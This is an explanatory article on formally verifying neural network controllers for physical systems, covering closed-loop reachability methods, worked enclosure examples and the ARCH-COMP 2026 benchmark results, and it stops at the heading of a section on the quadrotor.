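# The scale gap between neural controllers that can be formally verified and those that run on real hardware

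## What does it mean to verify a neural network controller?

A neural network controller is a trained network that steers a machine by turning measurements into commands, usually many times a second. Verifying it means proving mathematically that the machine will meet a stated requirement from every starting condition in a stated range. Most existing proofs concern small problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the twelve benchmarks of the field's annual competition, and no machine among them takes more than twelve numbers to describe. But *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reports that a neural network without such a proof steered the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device, ten thousand times a second. The paper showed by experiment that the controller worked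 and left the analysis of its robustness to later research.

### The control loop

One of the competition's benchmarks is a pole hinged to a cart on a straight rail. The cart must keep moving to stop the pole from falling over, like a hand balancing a broom.

Control engineers use the word *plant* for the physical system under control, here the cart and pole, or for the equations that represent it in a proof. The *policy*, or controller, is the function that computes the commands, here a neural network that sets the cart's acceleration. The *state* is everything needed to predict the plant's behavior, which for the cart and pole is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The *observation* is what the policy receives. In this benchmark it is nearly the same as the state, since the network receives all four quantities, with the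 angle given as its sine and cosine. The difference is much larger on the tokamak, where no sensor measures the plasma's shape directly and the policy has to work from magnetic readings.

A digital policy acts in *control steps*. At the start of each step it takes a measurement and computes a command, and the command then stays fixed until the next step begins, 0.02 seconds later in the case of the cart. Engineers call this sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold. With x for the state, u for the command and δ for the length of a step, the whole arrangement is

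x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), where u(t) = policy(x(kδ)) for kδ ≤ t < (k+1)δ.

The function f contains the physics. For the cart and pole it is short. If p is the cart's position and θ the pole's angle from upright, then

p″ = 2u and θ″ = [mℓ(g sin θ − 2u cos θ) − μθ′] / I,

where m, ℓ and I are the pole's mass, length and moment of inertia, g is gravity and μ is friction at the hinge. Gravity tips the pole further the more it leans, and the cart's acceleration, through the term in u, can push it back. When a policy receives measurements y instead of the full state, policy(y) takes the place of policy(x), which is the form that *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) uses.

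Plant and policy form a closed loop, because each command changes the state and the new state determines the next command. Much of the research on verifying neural networks leaves out the plant and proves properties of the network's outputs over a set of inputs, which is called *open-loop verification*. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper et al., 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tolerates a certain amount of noise. For the cart, open-loop verification might prove that the network always accelerates toward the side on which the pole leans. The pole could still fall if the accelerations were too weak or overshot. *Closed-loop verification* proves a property of the trajectories that the network and plant produce together, so it can show whether the pole stays up.

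### What a proof has to cover

A closed-loop claim needs an *initial set*, the starting states for which it is supposed to hold. In the cart benchmark, the cart starts within 0.1 metres of the centre of the rail and the pole within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of upright, both moving slowly. The claim also needs a *horizon*, the length of time it covers, which in this benchmark is ten seconds, or 500 control steps. Finally, it needs a *specification*, the property to prove. Here, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the angle's rate of change must all stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second to the tenth.

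*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the general form of such requirements. A reach property requires every trajectory from the initial set to enter a goal region at some step within the horizon. An avoid property requires that no trajectory touch the unsafe region at any step; the unsafe region may change with time. The cart's specification fits the avoid form if everything outside the narrow target box counts as unsafe from the eighth second on. It does not constrain the first eight seconds. The benchmark's description puts the ends of the rail half a metre from the centre, but its equations of motion contain no end stop, so a proof of the specification alone would not rule out the cart running off the rail in the third second and coming back.

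Simulation cannot provide a proof of this kind. Each run starts from one state, and the initial set contains infinitely many, so no finite batch of simulations can establish the claim (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*). Hardware tests have the same limit, but they have the large advantage of using the real plant. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), distinguishes verification from falsification and run-time monitoring. Falsification searches for a starting state that leads to a violation, but an unsuccessful search does not guarantee that none exists. Run-time monitoring watches the machine in operation and can halt it when something goes wrong. Both methods scale to larger systems than proof does but give weaker assurance.

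Verification tools work with sets of states so that they can cover infinitely many starts at once. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time, for any start in the initial set and any disturbance the model allows. If the reachable set never overlaps the unsafe region, the avoid property holds. As Kochdumper and colleagues note, tools generally cannot compute this set exactly for nonlinear plants, so they compute a *sound enclosure*, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is usually larger.

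Soundness carries over from one step to the next. Suppose the enclosure at step k contains every reachable state. The tool passes the whole enclosure through an approximation of the policy and plant, then enlarges the result by a guaranteed bound on the approximation error. The enlarged set must contain every true successor state. Xie and Alanwar give this argument as a short induction, and it holds however crude the approximation is. A crude approximation does loosen the enclosure, though, and the excess carries into the next step.

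### Verified, falsified, unknown

Tools for closed-loop verification return one of three verdicts. *Verified* means that the enclosure, and therefore every trajectory inside it, satisfies the specification. *Falsified* means that the tool has found at least one starting state in the initial set from which the loop violates the specification. Tools differ in the evidence they require for falsification. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random runs and, when one fails, recomputes it with sets, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical error. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, accepts a failing simulation as sufficient evidence on several benchmarks.

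*Unknown* means that the tool could establish neither. Typically the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, and the tool cannot determine whether a real trajectory enters that region or the overlap comes only from over-approximation. The verdict therefore gives no information about the controller. JuliaReach, another tool in the 2026 competition, returned "unknown" for a quadrotor that CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified with the same network and specification.

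The result of a verification attempt can depend on the set of initial states, as the cart-and-pole benchmark shows. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for the benchmark as stated. CORA returned "verified", but only after its developers had shrunk the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each of the four dimensions, which left about 2.6 per cent of the original volume. Both results are correct, but neither establishes whether the controller satisfies the benchmark in its original form.

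In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every closed loop containing a neural network, whether the loop will ever reach a given set of states. Their proof uses a plant that adopts each command as its new state, and a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. They choose the network's weights so that each pass carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that can only increase, decrease and test two whole numbers. Running the loop therefore runs a program, and the loop reaches the target set exactly when the program stops. No algorithm can tell in general whether such a program will stop, so none can decide reachability in general either. The proof relies on the loop having an unlimited number of steps. For a plant this simple, fixing the number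 of steps makes the question decidable, though answering it may take an enormous amount of computation.

### The theorem is about the model

A "verified" verdict applies to the equations used to model a system. It holds for a physical cart only to the extent that the equations describe that cart, including its motor delays, worn bearings and slightly bent rail. No computation on the equations can establish how closely they match the cart.

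Small modelling choices can change the result of verification. In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified a controller for a single pendulum under sample-and-hold, with a new command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, in which the command changes at every instant. The same controller fails under that assumption, because a run from one corner of the initial set misses the target region at the half-second deadline. The results are consistent because they concern two different models of the same pendulum.

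The plant model often approximates continuous motion with discrete time steps. In Akinwande and colleagues' model, the state moves in a straight line during each step, whereas a real machine moves along a curve. Xie and Alanwar prove their results for a plant that advances by a more accurate numerical method, fourth-order Runge–Kutta, and they state that the certificates apply to this step-by-step map. Extending them to continuous motion would require additional error bounds, which they describe but leave out of their computations.

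The usual way to allow for an imperfect model is to add a bounded disturbance and prove the specification for every disturbance within the bound. The competition's model of a small vehicle, for example, includes an error of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration. If the real machine never deviates from the equations by more than the bound, the proof covers it too. Whether this condition holds has to be checked empirically, and a wider bound makes the enclosure grow faster. The difficulty is more obvious when the plant model is itself a neural network fitted to data, an option that *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) provides for machines without usable equations. The enclosure is then sound for the fitted network, but how well the network matches the machine remains an open question.

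### Six measures of the gap

The size of the gap between controllers with proofs and those on real hardware depends on how it is measured. The most familiar measure is the size of the policy, which verification papers tend to give in neurons and machine learning papers in parameters, the adjustable weights and biases. The number of parameters per neuron varies between networks. The competition's vehicle controller has four inputs, one hidden layer of 500 neurons and two outputs, for a total of about 3,500 parameters. Its spacecraft-docking controller has nearly the same number of neurons, in two hidden layers of 256 each, but about 67,000 parameters because the two layers are densely connected. Size matters because enclosures loosen as networks grow, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that methods that compute enclosures can handle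 controllers with hundreds of neurons.

Observation dimension, the number of values the policy receives as input, is separate from state dimension, which describes the plant. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that closed-loop tools generally assume the policy receives a short list of state variables. A policy that works from a camera receives thousands of pixel values. The largest state dimension in the competition is twelve, but Shen and Chou report reachable-set computations for systems of up to 72 dimensions.

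The number of control steps is more informative than the horizon in seconds, because each step sends the enclosure through the network again and can add excess width. If every step widened the enclosure by one per cent and nothing shrank it back, it would be 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps and about 145 times too wide after 500. At the tokamak's control rate, 500 steps take a twentieth of a second. Real loops are less regular than this example, and a good controller does pull trajectories together, but Sasaki and colleagues also suspect that the high frequency of control steps is why most tools fail on the cart and pole.

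Calling a controller "verified" means little without stating the width of the initial set. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's specification after its developers cut the starting range from ±0.4 to ±0.004 in each of the six variables that vary. The proof is sound, but it covers few of the conditions in which a quadrotor might start.

For the most part, a plant either has explicit equations or does not. Methods that propagate sets need an accurate, deterministic model in a particular format, and according to Manganaris and colleagues, they have succeeded mostly in small simulated domains. These methods may not apply to a machine whose only model is a large simulation program or recorded data, even if its policy is small.

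None of these measures is enough on its own to show how hard a verification problem is. No tool in the 2026 competition verified the spacecraft-docking benchmark, which has four state variables, linear dynamics and 40 control steps, but two tools verified the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, nonlinear dynamics and 50 steps. Sasaki and colleagues blame the docking specification, a speed limit that varies with the distance to the target. The form of a specification cannot be quantified in the way that state variables or control steps can.

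The measures also trade off against each other. A tool can tighten its enclosures by splitting the initial set into smaller boxes and treating each one separately. CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor this way, using 1,024 boxes and close to an hour of computing. The work grows quickly with the number of dimensions, because halving a box along every side gives 16 pieces when four variables vary and 4,096 when twelve do. So a result for a system with many state variables may hold only for a very narrow initial set, and a long horizon may have been feasible only because the network was tiny.

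## How do reachability tools prove that a closed loop stays safe?

Reachability tools prove safety by computing, step by step, sets guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach. The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use for these sets and in how much they preserve of the relation between each state and the policy's command in that state. A tool that discards this relation can fail to verify even a very simple stable loop.

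### One control step

Kochdumper and colleagues describe the cycle that CORA follows, and most other tools work similarly. Each step starts with a set X that encloses the states the system could be in. The tool passes X through the network layer by layer. Multiplying by the weights and adding the biases is easy for most kinds of set, but it is harder to apply the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input, often ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The tool finds the range of inputs the neuron can receive, substitutes a simpler function over that range, and adds a bound on the difference. The result is a set U that contains every command the policy could issue from X.

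Next, the tool encloses the plant's motion under those commands. The command stays fixed during a step, so CORA treats it as an extra state variable that never changes:

x′ = f(x, u, w), u′ = 0,

where w is the disturbance. CORA computes one enclosure for the end of the step and another for all the times in between, because a machine can hit an obstacle between two measurements. It checks both against the specification. The tool then drops the command variable and repeats the cycle from the end-of-step enclosure, 500 times in the case of the cart and pole.

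Much of the avoidable error comes from how the tool combines states with commands. If it pairs every state in X with every command in U, it includes combinations that cannot occur, such as a cart at the left end of its range receiving the command meant for the right end.

### Boxes and the lost dependence

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. Interval arithmetic computes with these limits. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. A box needs only two numbers per variable, so the method is fast even in high dimensions. However, interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable as a separate unknown. If x lies in [−1, 1], it evaluates x − x as [−2, 2], although the answer is always zero.

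A one-dimensional loop shows how this can ruin a proof. Take the plant and policy

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + 0.5u(k), with u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x),

and let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. Without control, x would grow by a fifth at every step. The policy is a network of two neurons, one active for negative x and the other for positive x, and its output is exactly −x. The closed loop is therefore x(k+1) = 0.7x(k). The true set of states shrinks to [−0.7, 0.7] after one step and to about [−0.03, 0.03] after ten.

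Now suppose a tool uses plain intervals, and x lies in [−r, r]. Each of the two neurons has an output in [0, r], so u lies in [−r, r], which is correct. The plant equation then gives

[−1.2r, 1.2r] + [−0.5r, 0.5r] = [−1.7r, 1.7r].

The upper end of this interval comes from combining x = r with u = r, a command that pushes the state further from zero. The policy never issues that command at that state, but the two intervals don't record which commands go with which states. The enclosure grows by a factor of 1.7 at every step and reaches about [−200, 200] after ten steps, about 7,000 times too wide. It is sound, but the verdict for almost any useful specification would be "unknown".

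*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) analyses the same effect for linear plants in general. A tool can bound the effects of the plant and the controller separately, or it can add them first and bound the sum. In the example, separate bounds give 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, while adding first gives 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Most more elaborate methods are ways to add first when the network is more complex than −x.

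In more than one dimension, boxes also lose the dependence between state variables. A square that turns by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide to hold it. If a tool draws a new box after each of ten such turns, the width grows 32-fold, although the square never changes size. This is an example of the wrapping effect.

### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope preserves linear dependence by writing all the variables in terms of shared unknowns:

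Z = { c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ : every ζⱼ in [−1, 1] }.

The vector c is the centre, and the generators g₁ to gₚ are vectors giving the directions in which the set extends. Multiplying by a matrix or adding a constant changes only c and the generators, so linear layers and linear plants introduce no error. For example, a square is still represented exactly after it is rotated. If the state and the command both contain the unknown ζ₁, the ζ₁ terms can cancel when the tool adds the two.

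A ReLU does introduce error. If its input ranges over [a, b], with a negative and b positive, the zonotope enclosure that Kochdumper and colleagues give is

ReLU(x) = λx + μ ± μ, where λ = b/(b − a) and μ = −ab/(2(b − a)).

The ±μ becomes a new generator. In the example a = −r and b = r, so λ is 1/2 and μ is r/4. The two neurons together give u = −x ± r/2, so the next state is 0.7x ± r/4, which reaches at most 0.95r. The enclosure now shrinks slowly, to about ±0.6 after ten steps. Each such neuron adds a generator, so a tool has to merge generators occasionally to keep the set manageable, and merging loosens the enclosure.

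CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of the shared unknowns:

PZ = { c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ ⋯ αₚ^Eₚᵢ) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼHⱼ : every α and β in [−1, 1] }.

The exponents E are whole numbers, and G and H are generators. An α can appear in several terms, while each β multiplies a single generator. The points (α, α²), for instance, form an arc of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent. This lets CORA approximate a neuron by a quadratic function. One choice for ReLU is

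g(x) = b(x − a)²/(b − a)²,

which follows the bend more closely than a straight line can. In the example the squared terms of the two neurons cancel, the remaining error is half that of the zonotope, and the enclosure shrinks by a factor of 0.825 per step. When CORA combines the states with the commands, it keeps the unknowns they have in common, which is what rules out the impossible pairs.

The disadvantage is that the description of the set grows with every quadratic layer, because squaring a sum of h terms produces roughly h²/2 terms. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance with six hidden layers, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratics only in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest. Polynomials also cannot remove the error entirely for sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped activation functions. Xie and Alanwar show that no polynomial zonotope of any degree can exactly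 match a sigmoid's graph.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) applies the same principle to the whole loop. It describes each element, whether plant or network, by an expression in shared symbols, which preserves linear dependence from one element to the next.

### Linear bounds, splitting and exact encodings

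CROWN, a method from research on open-loop verification, encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how its current version works. For a ReLU whose input ranges over [a, b], with a negative and b positive,

s·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ b(x − a)/(b − a), for any slope s between 0 and 1.

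The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each neuron it substitutes the upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

The calculation can run through the plant equation as well as the network. In the example it gives

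(0.95 − 0.5s)x − 0.25r ≤ x(k+1) ≤ (0.95 − 0.5s)x + 0.25r,

so the enclosure reaches (1.2 − 0.5s)r on either side. With s = 1 this is 0.7r, the true value. With s = 1/2 it is 0.95r, the same as for the zonotope, and with s = 0 the enclosure grows by a fifth per step. The slope that suits the network alone is a poor guide here. The corresponding bound on u by itself is ±(1 + s)r, which is tightest at s = 0, the worst possible choice for the closed loop. CROWN's successors tune such slopes by gradient methods, and the result depends on which quantity they are bounding.

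Splitting the set at zero also gives the exact reachable set. On [0, r], one neuron passes its input through unchanged and the other outputs zero, so u = −x without approximation. The same holds on [−r, 0] with the neurons' roles swapped. The halves map to [0, 0.7r] and [−0.7r, 0], whose union is the exact set after one step. Neither half crosses zero in later steps, so one split is enough for all ten.

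This works only if the tool keeps treating u as a function of x. With plain intervals, the half [0, r] maps to [−0.5r, 1.2r], so the whole enclosure still grows by a factor of 1.2. Cutting [−r, r] into n equal pieces at every step scales the enclosure by a factor of 0.7 + 1/n, so plain intervals need at least four pieces before the enclosure shrinks, even in one dimension.

| Enclosure used in the example | Factor per step | Half-width after ten steps |
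|---|---|---|
| Intervals, u separate from x | 1.7 | 202 |
| Intervals, one split at zero | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Zonotope | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Polynomial zonotope, quadratic ReLU | 0.825 | 0.15 |
| Linear bounds with s = 1 | 0.7 | 0.028 |
| Split at zero, u linear in x | 0.7 | 0.028 |
| True set | 0.7 | 0.028 |

This ranking may not hold in general, because the example is linear and one-dimensional. Polynomial zonotopes have an advantage on plants with curved reachable sets, which does not appear in this example.

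α,β-CROWN automates splitting through branch and bound. It computes linear bounds on a box, and if they do not settle the question, it cuts the box in two and tries each half. One of its rules for choosing where to cut multiplies each variable's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of the box in that direction, then halves the box where the product is largest. The tool can also split a neuron, treating the case in which its input is positive separately from the case in which it is negative.

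Mixed-integer encodings represent these cases exactly. The relation y = ReLU(x), with x in [a, b], becomes four inequalities and a variable z that must be either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ bz, y ≤ x − a(1 − z).

Setting z = 1 forces y = x, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. A solver can then search for the largest and smallest possible next state, which in the example gives exactly ±0.7r. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, two tools associated with Stanford researchers, work this way. They also need a piecewise-linear description of the plant. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes how OvertPoly calculates lower and upper bounds on each nonlinear function at grid points, then joins them into a polyhedral enclosure of the function. The solver runs one minimisation and one maximisation for each state variable at each step.

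Computing the exact output takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with every undecided neuron. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the exact output of a ReLU network with v neurons can have up to 2^v separate convex pieces. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) avoids listing the pieces by adding yes-or-no variables to a zonotope, but each neuron still adds one yes-or-no variable, four continuous variables and three constraints. If a tool encodes several control steps at once to preserve the dependence between them, it needs a separate copy of the network for each step. For a network of 500 neurons and 50 steps, that could mean 25,000 yes-or-no variables.

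### Enclosing the plant's motion

The example has a linear plant in discrete time. Most real plants move continuously and nonlinearly, so the tool has to enclose the solutions of a differential equation as well. Many tools use Taylor models for this. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds everything the polynomial leaves out:

p(x) + Δ, for x in a fixed domain D.

*Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) gives a small example. The variable x, which ranges over [−1, 1], stands for the starting state, and (−0.5x² + 2x)t + x ± 0.1 describes the state at time t, for t between 0 and 1. At t = 1 this becomes −0.5x² + 3x ± 0.1. The polynomial still shows which end state belongs to which starting state, which a box would not.

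JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them in every control step. Connecting two existing tools directly would lose dependence between variables at each conversion, and Schilling and colleagues point out that the error would accumulate quickly. Their conversion keeps the linear part of the polynomial exactly and encloses only the rest in a box. For example, 0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7 becomes −0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 2.0 ± 0.3, because 0.6x₁² lies between 0 and 0.6. JuliaReach then keeps the original Taylor model of the state and replaces only the commands, so the conversion preserves the dependence among the state variables. Either half of the tool can also be exchanged for a better one. Kochdumper and colleagues nevertheless identify lost dependence in the conversion as JuliaReach's main bottleneck.

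CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the plant, with linear bounds for the network. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it combines the two symbolically, so the command enters the plant's Taylor model as a linear function of the state plus an error. It then splits the initial set where the result is too loose. The linear bounds scale to very large networks and run on GPUs, but the Taylor models run on CPUs.

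Taylor models become unreliable on wide sets, as Xie and Alanwar explain. A Taylor series approximates a function around one point and converges only as far as the nearest real or complex point where the function becomes infinite. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) is smooth for every real x but infinite at x = ±0.2i, so its series around zero converges only within 0.2 of zero. On [−1, 1], a Taylor enclosure of degree ten is 30 million times wider than the true range. Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomials inside polynomial zonotopes with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole interval, and the enclosure is then only 1.3 times too wide.

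The gain in closed loops is more modest. On one competition benchmark, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions agree to eight digits for the published initial set. When Xie and Alanwar widen that set, the Taylor version fails at 82 times the published width, while the Chebyshev version still succeeds at 100 times, the widest they tried. The choice makes no difference for plants with polynomial equations, and Chebyshev polynomials do not help with ReLU networks, where the difficulty is the sharp corner in the ReLU function.

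immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, avoids polynomials altogether. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, track the lower and upper corners of a box as a single system with twice as many variables as the plant. Each face of the box moves at a rate that bounds the plant's velocity on that face. The lower limit of variable i, for instance, changes at the lowest rate that the equation for xᵢ allows while xᵢ sits at that limit. No trajectory can then cross a face from the inside, and one simulated run of the doubled system bounds every run of the original.

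This takes very little compute, and graphics processors can run it on many boxes in parallel. To avoid the loss of dependence, Harapanahalli and colleagues bound the derivatives of the closed loop as a whole, which captures the stabilising effect of the controller. Derivative bounds can still be looser than those from ordinary interval rules. For (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables in [−0.1, 0.1], the ordinary rules give the exact range, [0, 0.04], while the derivative method gives [−0.08, 0.08]. The 2024 version also did not account for floating-point rounding, so its enclosures were sound only up to rounding error. For the 2026 competition, its developers added an algorithm that propagates general polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces at any angle.

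### One graph for plant and network

The mixed-integer tools analyze the plant and network together but do not scale to large networks. CROWN scales well, but its library of linear bounds covers only simple operations, and tools built on it have typically used other methods for the plant. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, combines the two approaches. It represents the entire run of the closed loop as one computation graph, a network of elementary operations. The graph contains a copy of the policy and a copy of the plant equations for every control step, and the state at the end of each step is an input to both copies in the next.

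To include the plant, CLIPPER starts from the same grid-based sandwich as OvertPoly and encloses it between two flat planes. If L(p) is the lower bound at grid point p, then for any choice of slopes a, the plane

a·x + min over p of (L(p) − a·p)

lies below the function everywhere on the grid's box. The upper plane follows in the same way. Because any slopes are sound, CLIPPER can tune them as CROWN tunes s. The plant equations now have the same kind of bound as a neuron, and a single backward pass can run through both. The calculation with s in the one-dimensional example is a miniature version of this.

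A single pair of planes bounds a strongly curved function loosely, so CLIPPER refines the graph by branch and bound. It can split a neuron or the state at any control step, and splitting a state tightens all the plant equations that depend on it. Open-loop verification has no intermediate states to split, only the input set and the neurons. CLIPPER chooses between splits by using gradients to estimate how much each would improve the final bound.

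Akinwande and colleagues tested intermediate splits on two benchmarks, limiting CLIPPER to 96 pieces. Splitting intermediate states produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the initial set alone, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer. Part of the extra time is spent computing separate enclosures for each new piece for the rest of the run, because the planes for later steps are valid only over the region CLIPPER built them for.

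CLIPPER computes reachable sets over time in two ways. By default, it computes a box for each step and starts the next step from that box. This keeps the dependence between state and command within a step but discards the dependence between state variables and between steps. If the resulting sets are too wide, CLIPPER expresses the later states as linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves more of the dependence that the default method discards. It still reports each reachable set as a box, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. Akinwande and colleagues consider this the likely reason that CORA does better on benchmarks in which a vehicle turns.

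The choice of planes trades precision against computing time. The equations for the unicycle, a simple model of a car, contain products such as speed times the cosine of the heading. Bounding each elementary operation separately gave reachable sets 3.3 times smaller than bounding the whole product with one pair of planes, but took seven times as long. CLIPPER uses the faster bound and relies on splitting to recover the precision. With this combination, it handled more of the competition's benchmarks in discrete time than any of the five tools in the comparison.

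### Working backward from the unsafe region

All these methods work forward from the initial set. A tool can also start from the unsafe region and compute which states could lead into it. In the one-dimensional example, a state can exceed 1.4 only if it exceeded 2 one step earlier and about 2.86 the step before that. The initial set [−1, 1] contains none of these states, so it is safe.

To prove an avoid property, FABRIC computes forward reachable sets for most of the horizon and backward reachable sets from the unsafe region for the last few steps. If no forward set touches the unsafe region and the last one does not overlap any backward set, no trajectory can reach the region within the horizon. The backward sets must contain every state from which a violation is possible, so they have to be overestimates.

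A reach property needs the opposite kind of approximation. FABRIC computes a backward set of states from which the loop is certain to enter the goal, and the proof succeeds if the last forward set lies entirely within it. If the backward set were too large, it would include states that miss the goal. Akinwande and colleagues find candidates for this set by sampling, then use an ordinary forward calculation to confirm that every state in the candidate reaches the goal.

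Running a network backward is difficult because many inputs can produce the same output. FABRIC handles this with mixed-integer optimisation. It begins with a large box that should contain all relevant states, computes a smaller box of possible predecessors, and repeats the calculation inside the smaller box until the box barely shrinks.

Because backward steps take more computation than forward ones, the FABRIC experiments use only a few of them. On the unicycle, combining 47 forward steps with three backward steps was four to seven times faster than using 50 forward steps when proving either property alone. Proving both properties requires separate backward runs, which reduces the speedup to a factor of two or three. On the cart with the rotating weight, which forward analysis verifies in only seconds, FABRIC was about three to five times slower.

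## How large are the closed loops that have been verified?

The largest plant with a complete proof at the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition is a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. Its controller has about 9,300 parameters, and the proof covers 50 control steps, or five seconds of flight. Some proofs cover larger networks on simpler plants, and one proof covers 500 steps, but only from a reduced range of starting states. Outside the competition, researchers have analyzed much larger sets of networks and a camera-based controller, after simplifying the problem in other ways.

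### The 2026 competition

The four tools that took part (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) all ran on the same 64-core server. Sasaki and colleagues call the networks "fairly simple". Each has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, takes at most 12 inputs, and sends at most six commands to the plant.

The table lists every benchmark. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes, some of which come from Akinwande and colleagues. Sasaki and colleagues do not give layer sizes for the double pendulum or the cart-pole. A tick means verified, a cross falsified, a question mark unknown, and a dash no reported result. An asterisk marks a proof that holds only for a smaller initial set than the benchmark specifies.

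| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Parameters | Control period | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 1,821 | 0.1 s | 50 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA), safety | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20,801 | 1 s | 20 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| TORA, reach (two controllers) | 4 | 3 × 20 | 961 each | 0.5 s | 10 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
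| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 3,502 | 0.2 s | 50 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VerticalCAS) | 3 | 5 × 20, nine networks | 1,949 each | 1 s | 10 | 3 ✓, 5 ✗ | 3 ✓, 5 ✗ | – | 2 ✓, 2 ✗ |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 751 | 0.05 s | 20 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not given | – | 0.05 s | 20 | ? | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 4 | not given | – | 0.02 s | 20 | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ |
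| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 13,546 | 0.1 s | 20 | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 8,963 | 0.1 s | 30 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓/✗ | ✓ |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 9,347 | 0.1 s | 50 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓* |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 67,586 | 1 s | 40 | ? | – | – | ✓* |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 4,610 | 0.2 s | 30 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ? |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 4,610 | 0.2 s | 30 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
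| Cart and pole | 4 | not given | – | 0.02 s | 500 | ✓* | ? | – | – |

All of immrax's results assume continuous feedback, so they apply to slightly different loops. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's attitude-control result as falsified in a table but describe it as verified in the text.

The quadrotor is the only plant with twelve state variables that has a proof. The airplane also has twelve, but JuliaReach found that its controller violates the specification within seven control steps. Finding one bad trajectory is much easier than enclosing every possible trajectory, so a falsified benchmark is weak evidence of how far proofs can scale. After the quadrotor, the largest plants with a proof have six state variables. The largest network with a proof has about 21,000 parameters and controls a plant with four state variables.

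Many of the initial sets are also narrow. In the attitude-control benchmark, each of the six variables starts within a range 0.01 wide. In VerticalCAS, the relative altitude starts within a band of four feet. Adaptive cruise control has a wider initial set, with the car in front starting anywhere along a 20-metre stretch of road, but its equations are linear except for a small drag term.

The VerticalCAS results also rely on a simplified model of the pilot. The controller advises a pilot, who can respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. The specification is meant to hold for all of these responses, which allow up to 59,049 sequences over ten steps. The competition instead lets tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The three verified results hold only under those assumptions.

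### The quadrotor

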